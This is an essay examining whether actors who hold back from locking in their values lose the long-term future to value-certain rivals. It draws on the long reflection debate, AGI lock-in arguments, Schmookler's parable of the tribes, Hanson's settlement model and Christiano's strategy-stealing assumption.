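# Does Restraint by Cautious Actors Cede the Future to Those Certain of Their Values?

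## What cautious actors hold back from, and why

People who study humanity's long-term future disagree about whether it is safe to be unsure of one's values. In this debate, a *cautious actor* is a person, group or state willing to put off irreversible choices because it may be wrong about what is valuable. A *value-confident actor* is sure enough of its values to act now to make them permanent or to take resources for them. The selection argument holds that waiting defeats its own purpose, because cautious actors lose influence to value-confident ones, who end up controlling the future.

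The worry that unguided evolutionary competition could lead humanity somewhere bad is at least two decades old. Bostrom described ways this could happen in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. To judge the argument, we need to know what cautious actors hold back from and what they expect to gain.

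### What waiting is worth

Suppose two value systems each have a 50% chance of being the right one. Suppose also that a future built on the right system is worth 1, a future built on the wrong one is worth 0, and nobody can rebuild it afterwards. An actor who picks today gets an expected value of 0.5, whichever system it picks. An actor who waits until its choice is 90% reliable gets 0.9. So even an actor with no dislike of risk, who cares only about the average result, does better to wait.

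Economists call this kind of gain quasi-option value, an idea introduced in 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also by Claude Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that planners can either keep or permanently clear for crops. The planners know what the crops will yield but not what the forest is worth. If they wait and the forest proves valuable, they keep it and end up with 320; if it proves ordinary, they clear it and end up with 140. A binding promise to keep the forest permanently would have given them 320 in the good case but only 60 in the bad one. In this example, waiting beats both clearing at once and permanent preservation, so an argument for waiting is not an argument for keeping things as they are.

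Delay helps only when the actor is uncertain, the act is irreversible, and the actor can learn something by waiting. As the OECD points out, delay gains nothing if the actor learns nothing in the meantime. Delay can also do permanent damage. For example, a government that waits for better climate science saves money but lets the warming continue.

When a choice is about values, the weakest part of the case for waiting is the assumption that people will learn from it. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who has argued at length for moral caution, observed in a 2018 interview that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. He inferred that people today are probably making errors as deep (excerpted by the forum writer MichaelA, 2020, in *Quotes about the long reflection*). This is a good reason to doubt current values, but a weaker reason to expect that more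 thinking would correct them. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that past moral progress might have been luck, which another thousand years of reflection could undo, MacAskill replied that good arguments do influence what people believe, though he called the force a weak one. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

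The 90% in the example is therefore an assumption, and perhaps a generous one. It matters because an actor that waits may lose the choice altogether. If losing the choice would leave it with nothing, and reflection would raise its reliability to 90%, the actor can accept up to a 44% chance of losing the choice and still do better on average than by choosing today. If reflection would raise its reliability only to 55%, it can accept a chance of about 9%.

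### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for waiting is the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what to aim for before acting irreversibly. Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, made it the second step of a strategy for humanity in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The first step, which he calls existential security, is lowering the risk of extinction or permanent collapse and keeping it low. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said the reflection could last for centuries and listed some questions it would address. Should humans alter their bodies and minds, and all in the same way? How should they govern a growing number of planets? Do they want one unified future or many different ones, and would the different ones need a constitution to prevent war between them?

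The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a reference entry on an effective altruism site, lists proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to "thousands or millions of years". MacAskill has defended ten thousand years by comparing the future of civilisation to a human life, where a pause that long would be like a few minutes' thought before choosing a career.

The proposal requires very little of most individuals but far more of anyone with the power to act on a large scale. Ord imagines a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with their own projects. In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill wanted "as little locked in as possible", which meant holding off from settling the stars and from building civilisation in any one way. He also thought it reckless to tell very capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. The systems could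 supply arguments, while humans would keep the judgement or hand it over gradually.

Critics have mostly attacked the order of the steps. The entry on the EA Forum records the objection that making humanity safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions, for instance about global government or space settlement, which the reflection is supposed to inform. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Precipice* adds that some philosophy cannot wait, since people need it to decide which risks to reduce first. It also points out that a humanity that avoids extinction may still end up stuck in a terrible state. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a related point about option value. Careful, modest descendants who are willing to change course would use their options well, but most of the bad outcomes occur in worlds where such people never get control.

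These objections weaken the idea that humanity can wait simply by abstaining, but not the case for waiting itself. MacAskill concedes as much in *What We Owe the Future*, where he describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests, among other things, international norms to keep any single country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits could also impose its own values permanently.

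### Why AI makes the question pressing

This is urgent only if someone can make a choice about values last. For most of history nobody could, because rulers died and their heirs thought differently, neighbours invaded, or soldiers changed sides. Hitler's Reich, which he said would last a thousand years, fell after twelve.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim that people could use AGI to preserve detailed values and run institutions that pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

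They first argue that writing preserves only a few of an author's opinions. No one can ask the writers of the Bible about gene editing, for example, but a stored mind, whether a copy of a human brain or a purpose-built AI, could answer new questions in the spirit of the old values. Digital copies also need not decay. If an institution keeps many copies and follows the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts the result falls exponentially with the number of copies.

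The institution then needs staff who stay loyal, which depends on learning to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. This alignment problem was unsolved when Finnveden and colleagues wrote, but they suspect that enough time and effort could produce an adequate solution. Even a well-aligned system's values might drift as it learns, because they may not be separable from the rest of its knowledge. The remedy is to start several fresh copies of the original system whenever a hard case arises, brief them in different ways, and let them confer. An institution that still feared drift could forbid the lines of thought that cause it, or halt philosophy altogether.

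Finally, an institution that already dominated the world could defend itself by building loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than any opposition could. It could also watch everyone closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space.

Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about loyalty, since they cannot rule out every source of drift. Hanson had raised a similar doubt a year earlier, objecting that firms, cities and software can all outlive people, yet their values still change. Resetting AI systems to an original copy would answer him directly, but so far only in theory. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. If so, dictatorships end mostly because of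 other people, and the argument depends less on immortal rulers than on AI systems taking over the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel.

All of this concerns what is feasible. MacAskill has since offered numbers on how likely it is. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. In a summary of that paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress, begins within ten years at over one in three. These are one philosopher's estimates, and the list of mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence* may be more useful. It includes institutions that AI enforces, the power to design new beings who endorse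 the existing order, which would make surveillance unnecessary, and the power of individuals to edit their own minds, which a zealot could use to make himself permanently unable to doubt.

*Lock-in* is the usual name for a state in which some values or rulers become fixed for a very long time. Ord uses it for cases where key features of civilisation become almost impossible to alter. Finnveden and colleagues define it by prediction instead. In their definition, a feature of the future is locked in once far fewer outcomes remain at all likely than before, even if the people in charge could still change course but never will. As they acknowledge, this includes a wise society that has made up its mind after millennia of thought. Cautious actors don't object to lock-in of that kind, but they want to avoid lock-in that happens before a society has done that thinking.

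Cautious actors may also fail to notice lock-in as it approaches. A dominant government could make itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, while growing surer of its values. Finnveden and colleagues note that such a process might contain no sharp point at which lock-in happens. An actor who has resolved never to make an irreversible choice could still make one gradually, through steps that are each sensible as a safety measure.

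### Restraint over values, over resources, over means

"Restraint" can mean declining to lock in one's values, declining to take resources and power, or declining to use certain means, such as lying, coercion or attack. Writers often don't distinguish these. A government that gathers energy and territory but leaves its constitution open to amendment is restrained only about values. A pacifist sect that is certain of its creed is restrained about means and perhaps nothing else. The long reflection, as MacAskill describes it, calls for restraint about values and also about resources, because it leaves the stars unsettled.

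The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a July 2025 talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, gives examples of how each kind might put an actor at a disadvantage. On values, agents that reflect less may gain ground because they don't stop to question a monstrous strategy that they would reject on reflection. On resources, he imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. Anybody who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse to burn it, and might reach the next one second. On means, a ruthless rival will lie, cheat and steal where a decent agent will not. Carlsmith presents these as possibilities, and says the severity of the locust problem depends on the physics of space settlement, in which he claims no expertise.

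The reasons behind the three kinds of restraint differ as well. Option value directly supports leaving one's values open. It supports leaving resources alone only where taking them is irreversible or takes the choice away from others, because holding resources does not by itself commit anyone to a particular goal. People mostly refuse to lie or attack because they think it wrong, and would refuse even if they were certain of their goals. Uncertainty adds another reason, since an actor that may be mistaken has a weaker claim to force its plans on everyone else.

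People in this debate disagree mostly about which kind of restraint puts cautious actors at a disadvantage: leaving their values open, not gathering resources, or refusing to use certain means. Some think that leaving values open does little harm, but that failing to gather resources loses the future. They would have cautious actors gather power now, decide later how to use it, and copy whatever works for their rivals. Others think that any of the three can ruin an actor who practises it alone, so they would bind everyone to the same restraint through a world government or agreements strong enough to hold. Those who fear that scruples about means will prove fatal would have a cautious actor strike first and take control before an actor certain of its values can.

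## The argument that restraint is selected against

All three strategies are based on the assumption that some kind of restraint is a disadvantage. The argument for this is older than the debate about AI and draws on wars between early societies, the spread of farming and the settlement of space. In its strongest form, the argument is that the losses of restrained groups accumulate over generations, until almost everyone left either descends from groups that showed no restraint or has copied them.

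### The parable of the tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) tried to explain why ten thousand years of civilisation have served human needs so badly. He argued that civilisations evolve roughly as Darwin thought species do, which takes only a variety of forms and some consistent test that decides which of them last. Among societies with no ruler above them, he argued, that test is power. He thought most people assume, without saying so, that societies discover new ways of living and keep whichever suit them best, but that history ought to have gone better if this were true.

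Schmookler asks the reader to imagine a group of tribes within reach of one another, all peaceful except one, which wants to expand. In his account, each neighbour faces one of four possible fates, all of which spread the ways of power. The aggressor may destroy the tribe and take its land, or conquer the tribe and remake it to serve the conqueror. The tribe may abandon its homeland for some remote and undesirable place. Or it may defend itself successfully, which means matching the aggressor's weapons and organisation and so becoming more like the enemy.

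In this story, any one tribe can end peace for everyone, so "no one is free to choose peace", as Schmookler puts it. Even if a hundred tribes are each 99% likely to stay peaceful, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%.

Imitation is the most awkward of the four fates for a cautious actor, because the tribe keeps its independence but loses the way of life it was defending. Schmookler thought the pressure to imitate extended well beyond weapons, since a society's strength also depends on its politics, economy and beliefs, and on the psychology of its members.

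This selection can happen even if nobody cares much about power. Schmookler compares it to a species of British moth that darkened over generations as coal dust coated its surroundings, because predators could easily spot the pale ones. Darkness helped the moths survive without becoming the purpose of their lives. Similarly, a people might care mostly about religion or music and still owe its survival to its army. Selection can also be slow. Schmookler allows that weak societies may live beside strong ones for centuries before a stronger neighbour attacks them.

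That slowness makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that a surviving peaceful society's turn has not come yet. The parable also omits an obvious fifth outcome, in which the peaceful tribes form an alliance and together outmatch the aggressor. Schmookler could answer that an alliance fit for war is a kind of imitation. But it is a mild kind if the allies can keep their customs at home.

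### How farming displaced foraging

Assadi offers the spread of farming as a real case. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. As their populations grew, they fought foragers over land and tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and over thousands of years nearly all of humanity came to live by farming.

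Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in the history of the human race. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across continents, and a band that preferred foraging could not stop its neighbours from planting.

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that nobody chose, whether it is good or bad. Most foragers would probably have refused to take up farming, but most people now alive depend on it and are richer, longer-lived and better educated than almost anyone before them. The example therefore supports the claim that competition can override what people want, but it weakens the assumption that the result must be bad.

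Modern societies also seem to survive many choices that make them less competitive. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks they could compete better if they relaxed the rules. Assadi suspects this freedom may be temporary. Incomes are now far above subsistence, which leaves room for waste, but they cannot rise forever on fixed resources, and population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also now changes too fast for any set of institutions to beat all the others before conditions shift, but if invention slows, the best-adapted institutions will have time to spread everywhere. Both points concern a distant future in which growth or invention has stalled, so they are of little help to someone worried about the next few decades.

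### Selection among settlers and digital minds

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how selection would act on settlers spreading through space. A "seed" lands at an oasis, such as a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds, many of which die on the way. Whoever lands first gets the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property claims ahead of ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Settlers have different preferences, and each colony is free to act on its own.

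If colonies at the front regularly more than replaced themselves, some lineage could give up a little of that growth for speed, by launching its seeds sooner or sending them further, and still increase its numbers while pulling ahead of the others. That lineage would become the new front. This would continue until there was no surplus growth left to trade for speed. In Hanson's model, the front therefore moves at the highest value of x/T for which G is at least 1, where x is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, T is the time between them, and G is the expected number of surviving seeds each colony delivers. At the leading edge, only one seed from each colony survives on average to found a new one, however many the colony launches.

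In this model, settlers who stop to enjoy an oasis lose out even though nobody attacks them, because they fall behind and others take the oases ahead first.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In his model, settlers in a hurry ignore any resource that takes too long to exploit, leaving vast amounts of matter and starlight unused. Hanson allows that slower waves of settlers, with quite different preferences, might later use what the first wave left behind. He did not model their behaviour in detail, and called this perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He therefore has a good argument that hasty settlers win at the frontier, but not that their values eventually prevail everywhere.

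The argument also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's settlers, who move in short hops, with those who cross very long distances in a single flight. Short hops give selection many generations to act, but long flights involve only a few, so competition among the settlers might lead to different strategies.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* applies similar reasoning to minds. Suppose people can copy their minds onto computers and edit the copies. Copies that drop play, humour and leisure get more work done, earn more, and can afford to make more copies of themselves. In his more extreme scenario, minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised software that performs it better, until a rich and complex economy runs with nobody conscious in it. No one yet knows whether a capable mind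 could do without consciousness, so this is only a possibility. Assadi adds that such competition changes what decision-makers want, so a society that later managed to stop competing would still choose its future using the altered values.

### What the argument assumes

The prediction that cautious actors will lose follows from these cases only if values differ in competitive strength, groups pass their values on, the contest lasts long enough, and nothing stops it.

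The cases support the premise that values differ in competitive strength, but none of the losing groups loses because it is unsure what is valuable. Peaceful tribes lose because they do not arm, foragers because they feed fewer people from the same land, and leisurely settlers because they stop. To apply these cases to cautious actors, someone has to show that doubt about values makes a group weaker in war, less productive or slower to expand. Perhaps it does, since people who doubt their aims may find it harder to demand sacrifices for them, or may leave resources alone in case taking them turns out to be wrong. But the parable and the settlement model do not establish that doubt has these effects.

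Selection also requires the winners' successors to resemble them, and in human history they often have not. The Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, but by 1295 their ruler in Persia had converted to Islam. AI could make resemblance much more likely because digital minds could copy their values with almost no errors, which is also why AI could make lock-in possible. But exact copying would help cautious groups too. Hanson assumes that settlers' values are either diverse or prone to change. If every group copied its values perfectly and none was ruthless at the start, there would be no ruthless group for selection to favour.

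### How long a growth gap takes

Whether the contest lasts long enough depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose a cautious group holds 90% of all resources and grows at 2% a year, while a rival holds the other 10% and grows at 3%, both compounding continuously. The cautious group starts out nine times as large, and after t years the rival has gained on it by a factor of e^(0.01t). The two are level when that factor reaches 9, which takes ln(9)/0.01 years, or about 220. After another 220 years, the rival holds 90%.

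Faster growth can make this catch-up time much shorter. If AI let the cautious group grow 30% a year and its rival 50%, the rival would catch up in about 11 years.

A bigger head start helps little, because the time a group stays ahead rises only with the logarithm of its lead. A cautious group that began with 99% of resources would stay ahead for about 460 years at the slow rates and 23 at the fast ones. Narrowing the gap between the growth rates helps much more, since halving it doubles the time.

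The cautious group does not get poorer in any of these cases. When the rival catches up at the slow rates, the cautious group has 81 times what it started with, but a smaller share of the total. How much that matters depends on what the group wants and on whether a larger rival can use force to take what the group still has.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the gap lasts. Over a reflection of ten thousand years, a gap of 0.02 percentage points a year would wipe out most of a nine-to-one lead. But no economy can grow at 2% a year for that long, because it would multiply by about 10^87, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once growth runs into physical limits, a rival can gain a larger share only by taking what others hold.

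A lasting gap in growth rates must also come from something the cautious group cannot or will not copy. A rival that grows faster because of a better machine loses that advantage when others build the machine. A group that pauses once for a year and then grows as fast as everyone else stays behind by the same proportion.

### Whether a long reflection could stop the contest

The remaining premise is that nothing stops the contest. Hanson himself treats this as an open question. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the mix of reckless and restrained settlers would depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future.

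A long reflection would itself be an attempt to stop the contest, and Hanson thinks it is a terrible idea. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argues that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that push in the same direction, rather than from a few momentous decisions. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. A rule against nuclear attack leaves almost all of these choices alone, but a ban on irreversible change would have to govern them for centuries. Hanson says any authority able to do that would deserve the name "world government".

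Hanson also doubts that the ban would ever end. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

This is a powerful objection to halting all irreversible change, but not every version of the long reflection requires that. Ord asks for confidence before each bold step that could lock in much of the future, and guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough to keep humanity safe. Hanson grants that we might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. They disagree about whether a few areas would be enough.

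In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critique that Hanson quotes, Stocker adds that a group would have a selfish reason to break the pause if it believed that being first to explore the galaxy was worth more to it than anything the reflection would produce. Other groups could see this and would have less reason to keep waiting for a reflection that may never finish, which would make a breach even more likely. Stocker compares this to the Allies' decision to develop nuclear weapons, despite the danger to humanity, in order to deny them to the Axis.

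Stocker concludes that everyone would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero. That is too strong, because the pause fails only if actors can benefit from breaking it, and they won't benefit if others can detect and stop a launch. But Stocker expects such enforcement to require authoritarian institutions, which raises the objection about the order of the steps again.

### When waiting defeats itself

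Even if the premises are true enough that waiting carries a real risk of losing to a rival, waiting may still be the better bet. In the earlier example, an actor who chooses today gets 0.5 on average, and one who waits gets 0.9. Let p be the chance that waiting hands the future to a rival, and let r be the value of the future the rival would create. Waiting is worth 0.9(1 − p) + rp. If r is at most 0.5, waiting beats choosing today whenever p is below 0.4/(0.9 − r).

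If a rival's victory is worth 0, the threshold is 4/9, which is the 44% given earlier. It changes a great deal with the value of that victory:

| Value of a rival's victory | Risk at which waiting stops paying, if reflection would be 90% reliable | The same, if reflection would be 55% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as the right future is good) | 21% | 3% |
| 0 | 44% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 17% |
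| 0.5 | none short of certain defeat | none short of certain defeat |

The rival's victory could plausibly be worth 0.5. The example began with two value systems, each equally likely to be right. If the rival is certain of one of them and the cautious actor cannot tell which is right, the rival's victory has that value. Losing to the rival is then no worse for the cautious actor than choosing today, and waiting is better whenever reflection finishes in time. So even if cautious actors usually lose to value-confident ones, waiting is a mistake only if the rival's future is also worse than the one the cautious actor would build on its present best guess.

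There is some reason to expect the outcome to be worse, because a long contest selects for strength, not for values that thoughtful people find plausible. Assadi points out that selective fitness and moral desirability are different properties, and that it would be strange to assume they match perfectly. They need not be opposed either, since evolution shaped much of today's world, which contains many good things.

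Much of the disagreement over the long reflection depends on this judgement. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant agrees with Hanson that the long reflection is rather dystopian but thinks uncontrolled competition would be worse, citing as an example *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy run by emulated human brains. Another participant calls the dispute a difference in values, saying that Hanson is not trying to make the future good by present human standards. Hanson replies that he does have values, and that the world in his book probably contains more of what he values than today's world. He would prefer that world, left unconstrained, to an eternal reflection.

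Two people who agree about every growth rate could still disagree about whether to wait, because they value a competitive future differently. Someone who rates that future highly has little to fear from losing, while someone who expects it to consist of joyless or unconscious workers will give it little or negative value.

The threshold applies to the total risk over the whole wait, so a long wait stays below it only if the annual risk is tiny. At 1% a year, the total passes 4/9 after about 58 years. A ten-thousand-year reflection would stay below it only if the annual risk were under about one in 17,000. This favours a short reflection, especially if people do most of their learning early on. Another participant in the EA Forum discussion argues that advanced AI will probably arrive within a century or two, so a reflection that takes several centuries may reach its conclusions too late for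 them to matter.

On the other hand, the calculation overstates the case for acting now, because it assumes that an actor who chooses today is sure to get its way. If that actor would still lose to the rival 20% of the time, and the rival's victory is worth 0, the acceptable risk from waiting rises from 44% to about 56%.

### Contests that harm everyone and contests that harm only good values

A cautious actor's options for reducing the risk depend on who wants the contest to stop. Carlsmith distinguishes contests that leave every competitor worse off than some available alternative from contests that put only good values at a disadvantage. An arms race can be the first kind. Each side would rather spend some of the money on something else but arms because the other does, so both have a reason to accept a limit if they can trust it.

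When a contest harms only good values, the winners have no reason to agree to limit it. Two groups that both want to use the stars for something can agree not to waste them in a race, but a group that values expansion for its own sake would give up what it wants by agreeing.

The parable of the tribes contains both problems. The aggressor gains land and subjects and has no wish to stop. The tribes that arm against it may then fear one another and end up in an arms race none of them wanted. A treaty could end the defenders' arms race, but it would restrain the aggressor only if the defenders were strong enough to enforce it.

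It is harder to say whether farming left everyone worse off. Early farmers were sicklier than foragers, but they had more food from each piece of land and more people to defend it, and they might well have refused an offer to go back to foraging.

Schmookler thought that people first fought because they needed room to live, but that continued selection came to favour those whose hunger for power exceeded their material needs. If he is right, a contest that everyone regrets at first is gradually taken over by competitors who do not want to stop, and an agreement to end it becomes harder to reach the longer it goes on.

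## The reply that power can be gathered now and its use decided later

One reply to the selection argument is that cautious actors should compete as hard as anyone for money, territory and technology, and leave open only what to use them for. A family that cannot decide whether to emigrate or start a business can still save money in the meantime, and the bank pays it the same interest as a family with a plan. If cautious actors can do the same on a far larger scale, doubt about values is no handicap.

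The best-known version of this reply is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He was mainly concerned with AI systems whose goals their makers did not intend, but the reasoning applies to any contest between holders of different values. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain the group a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money, energy and computing power. A constitution that permanently establishes one religion also shapes the future, but a founder who later changes faith cannot redirect its influence.

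### Why a large group can copy a small one

Suppose AI systems with unintended goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Now suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and each group does whatever the AI systems do. If all 100 groups are equally well placed, each can expect 1% of the future, so the humans together can expect 99%.

Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which proves a version of it. In Taylor's model, each player chooses an action and a rule then divides a prize among them. The game is "unit-sum", meaning that the shares are never negative and always add up to one. It is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. The share may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows.

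Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact is. The coalition has to know the opposition's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the other players choose their actions. It then splits into k − 1 groups, each the size of the opposition, and each group independently chooses its actions with those same probabilities. By symmetry, all k groups expect the same share, so the opposition can expect at most 1/k. For example, when k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the prize.

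A large group can copy small ones by dividing itself, but a small group cannot act like a large one. Taylor illustrates this disadvantage with a game. Each player names one of k options, and the players who named the most popular option share the prize. A majority can pick an option at random and name it together. An outsider has only a 1/k chance of naming the same option, so with enough options the majority takes nearly everything.

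This makes cautious actors' combined share of resources more important than strength of conviction. As long as cautious actors hold most of the world's resources, a small group of zealots in Taylor's model cannot expect to get much more than its share. If cautious actors hold only a minority, the theorem gives them no guarantee, and they depend on the others not uniting against them.

The guarantee is also weaker than the case of 99% against 1% suggests. It rises in steps of a half, two-thirds, three-quarters and so on, so a coalition with 60% of the players can count on only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible, since in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

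Real rivals also hide their plans, start from unequal positions and can destroy what they are competing for. Taylor pointed out that the best way to gain resources also depends on an actor's circumstances, so an actor copying a rival has to work out how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, then do the same with its own. She did not think it obvious how to do this.

So the theorem does not show that cautious actors can keep up in practice. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, suggested to Christiano that "strategy-stealing" was better described as a goal than as an assumption. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but he agreed that the project of making it true deserved its own name.

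### Letting AI systems compete while people think

Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* describes how people might compete and deliberate at the same time. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements, and "competition" to mean activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who would like to work out their differences. They could stop competing until they had finished, as in a long reflection, but they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage, which Christiano calls "a tall order". He suggests that they keep competing but prevent the competition from affecting their conclusions.

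Without AI, Alice and Bob can compete first and think afterwards only to a limited extent, because years of competing would change them both. With AI systems that do what their owners intend, they could leave the competing to the systems, which would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Before long, Alice's and Bob's own efforts would make so little difference to the competition that they could spend all their time thinking. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use what had been gathered.

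In the comments on the essay, Christiano said he had imagined biological humans deliberating for at least ten years, and perhaps a generation, though he was no longer sure that even this was realistic. That would be much shorter than MacAskill's ten thousand years, but it would leave time for a good deal of ordinary moral and political argument.

This plan keeps restraint over values but gives up restraint over resources, so it is incompatible with the version of the long reflection in which humanity leaves the stars alone, unless every rival leaves them alone too. It also makes restraint over means harder to keep, because an actor that refuses to lie has to compete without copying a rival's propaganda, even if it can copy the rival's factories.

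Dai doubted that an AI system could be both obedient and fully competitive. A system with its own fixed goal can follow any plan that serves the goal, however intricate. A system that defers to its owner has to go along with the owner's mistakes, and the owner may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to ask for it. Christiano answered that the owner doesn't need to understand the strategy, because the instruction could be as broad as acquiring flexible influence and keeping the owner in control of it. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to assume narrow instructions when arguing that such systems would be safe, and broad ones when arguing that they would be competitive. Christiano replied that the narrow instructions applied to one step in training, not to the finished system.

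They did not resolve this. It matters a great deal in a contest between humans and machines with their own goals, but less in one between cautious people and zealots. Both groups would have to give their AI systems much the same order, to gather resources and stay under control, and both would suffer if obedient systems turned out to be slow.

### Advantages that have little to do with certainty

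Christiano's essay lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and Carlsmith's talk adds more. Many of these failures would hurt cautious actors, but no more than they would hurt actors who have decent values and are certain of them.

The simplest reason a small group can gain a larger share of the future is that other people spend resources on the present. If a group with 1% of the world's resources puts everything into influencing the future, while everyone else puts in a tenth of their 99%, the total is 10.9% of the world's resources. The group contributed 1 of those 10.9 percentage points, so it can expect about 9% of the future instead of 1%.

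Christiano regards this as a one-time loss. He compares each person to two investors, one who spends everything on the present and one who saves everything for the future. The saver's money can grow as fast as the rival's, so the 9% does not keep rising. But if people keep drawing on their savings, the savings grow more slowly than the rival's and the loss compounds. Dai thought Christiano was too relaxed even about a single loss, since people might decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the future, and by then much of its potential value would be gone.

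Patient actors benefit from this failure. A cautious actor has a special reason to save, because it expects to know better later how to use the savings, while a person who is certain that only present pleasure matters will save nothing.

Holders of simple, explicit values may also find it easier to work together. A thousand agents who all want more of the same measurable thing can quickly agree on a plan and easily check whether a new AI system or institution serves their aim. People with complicated and half-articulated values will find both tasks harder. But people can also be certain of complicated values, and sects have split over fine points of doctrine about which each side was certain. "Gather resources now and decide later" is also a simple aim, which people who disagree about almost everything else could share, at least until they had to decide. Ease of cooperation could therefore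 favour either side, and the history of dogmatic groups, discussed later, is better evidence than either consideration.

Carlsmith's "locusts" present a harder problem, because copying them can destroy the resources a cautious settler wants to save for later. Up to a point, the settler can expand just as they do. A ship that carries an order to await further instructions is hardly heavier than one that carries an order to keep expanding. If the extra load slowed it by one part in a billion, it would fall only ten light years behind on a journey of ten billion light years. If the fastest strategy is to burn whole galaxies for fuel, the settler would still benefit from copying it as long as each galaxy burned gained it more than one other. Beyond that point, the settler would destroy more of what it had set out to collect than it gained, while the locust would lose nothing it cared about.

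But a value-confident actor who wants to fill the galaxies with happy people, or even with paperclips, has the same problem. Power-maximising values have an advantage over any values that would spend resources on something other than power, however firmly anyone holds them. Carlsmith, who came to regret the word "locusts" and suggested "power maximiser" instead, admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible values for ones that would beat good values, while real competition may never produce them. If power-maximisers did win, their world might still contain some things worth having.

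Scruples about means are similar. They stop an actor from copying a ruthless rival, but many people with strict rules are entirely certain of their values. Carlsmith also points out that actors with bad aims may have rules of their own. An actor unsure of its goals but willing to do anything for power would not have this handicap.

One of Carlsmith's cases may even count against value-confident actors. Actors who care little about what their successors value don't need to prevent value drift, so they can adopt a powerful new AI design at once while others test whether it will stay loyal. An actor determined to preserve an exact creed would have a great deal to test. A cautious actor needs its successors to remain honest and open to argument, which may be no easier to verify but leaves them free to change their minds.

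### Where doubt itself is a handicap

Other failures are more directly connected to doubt. The clearest occurs in bargaining, where the outcome can depend on both what each side values and how strong it is.

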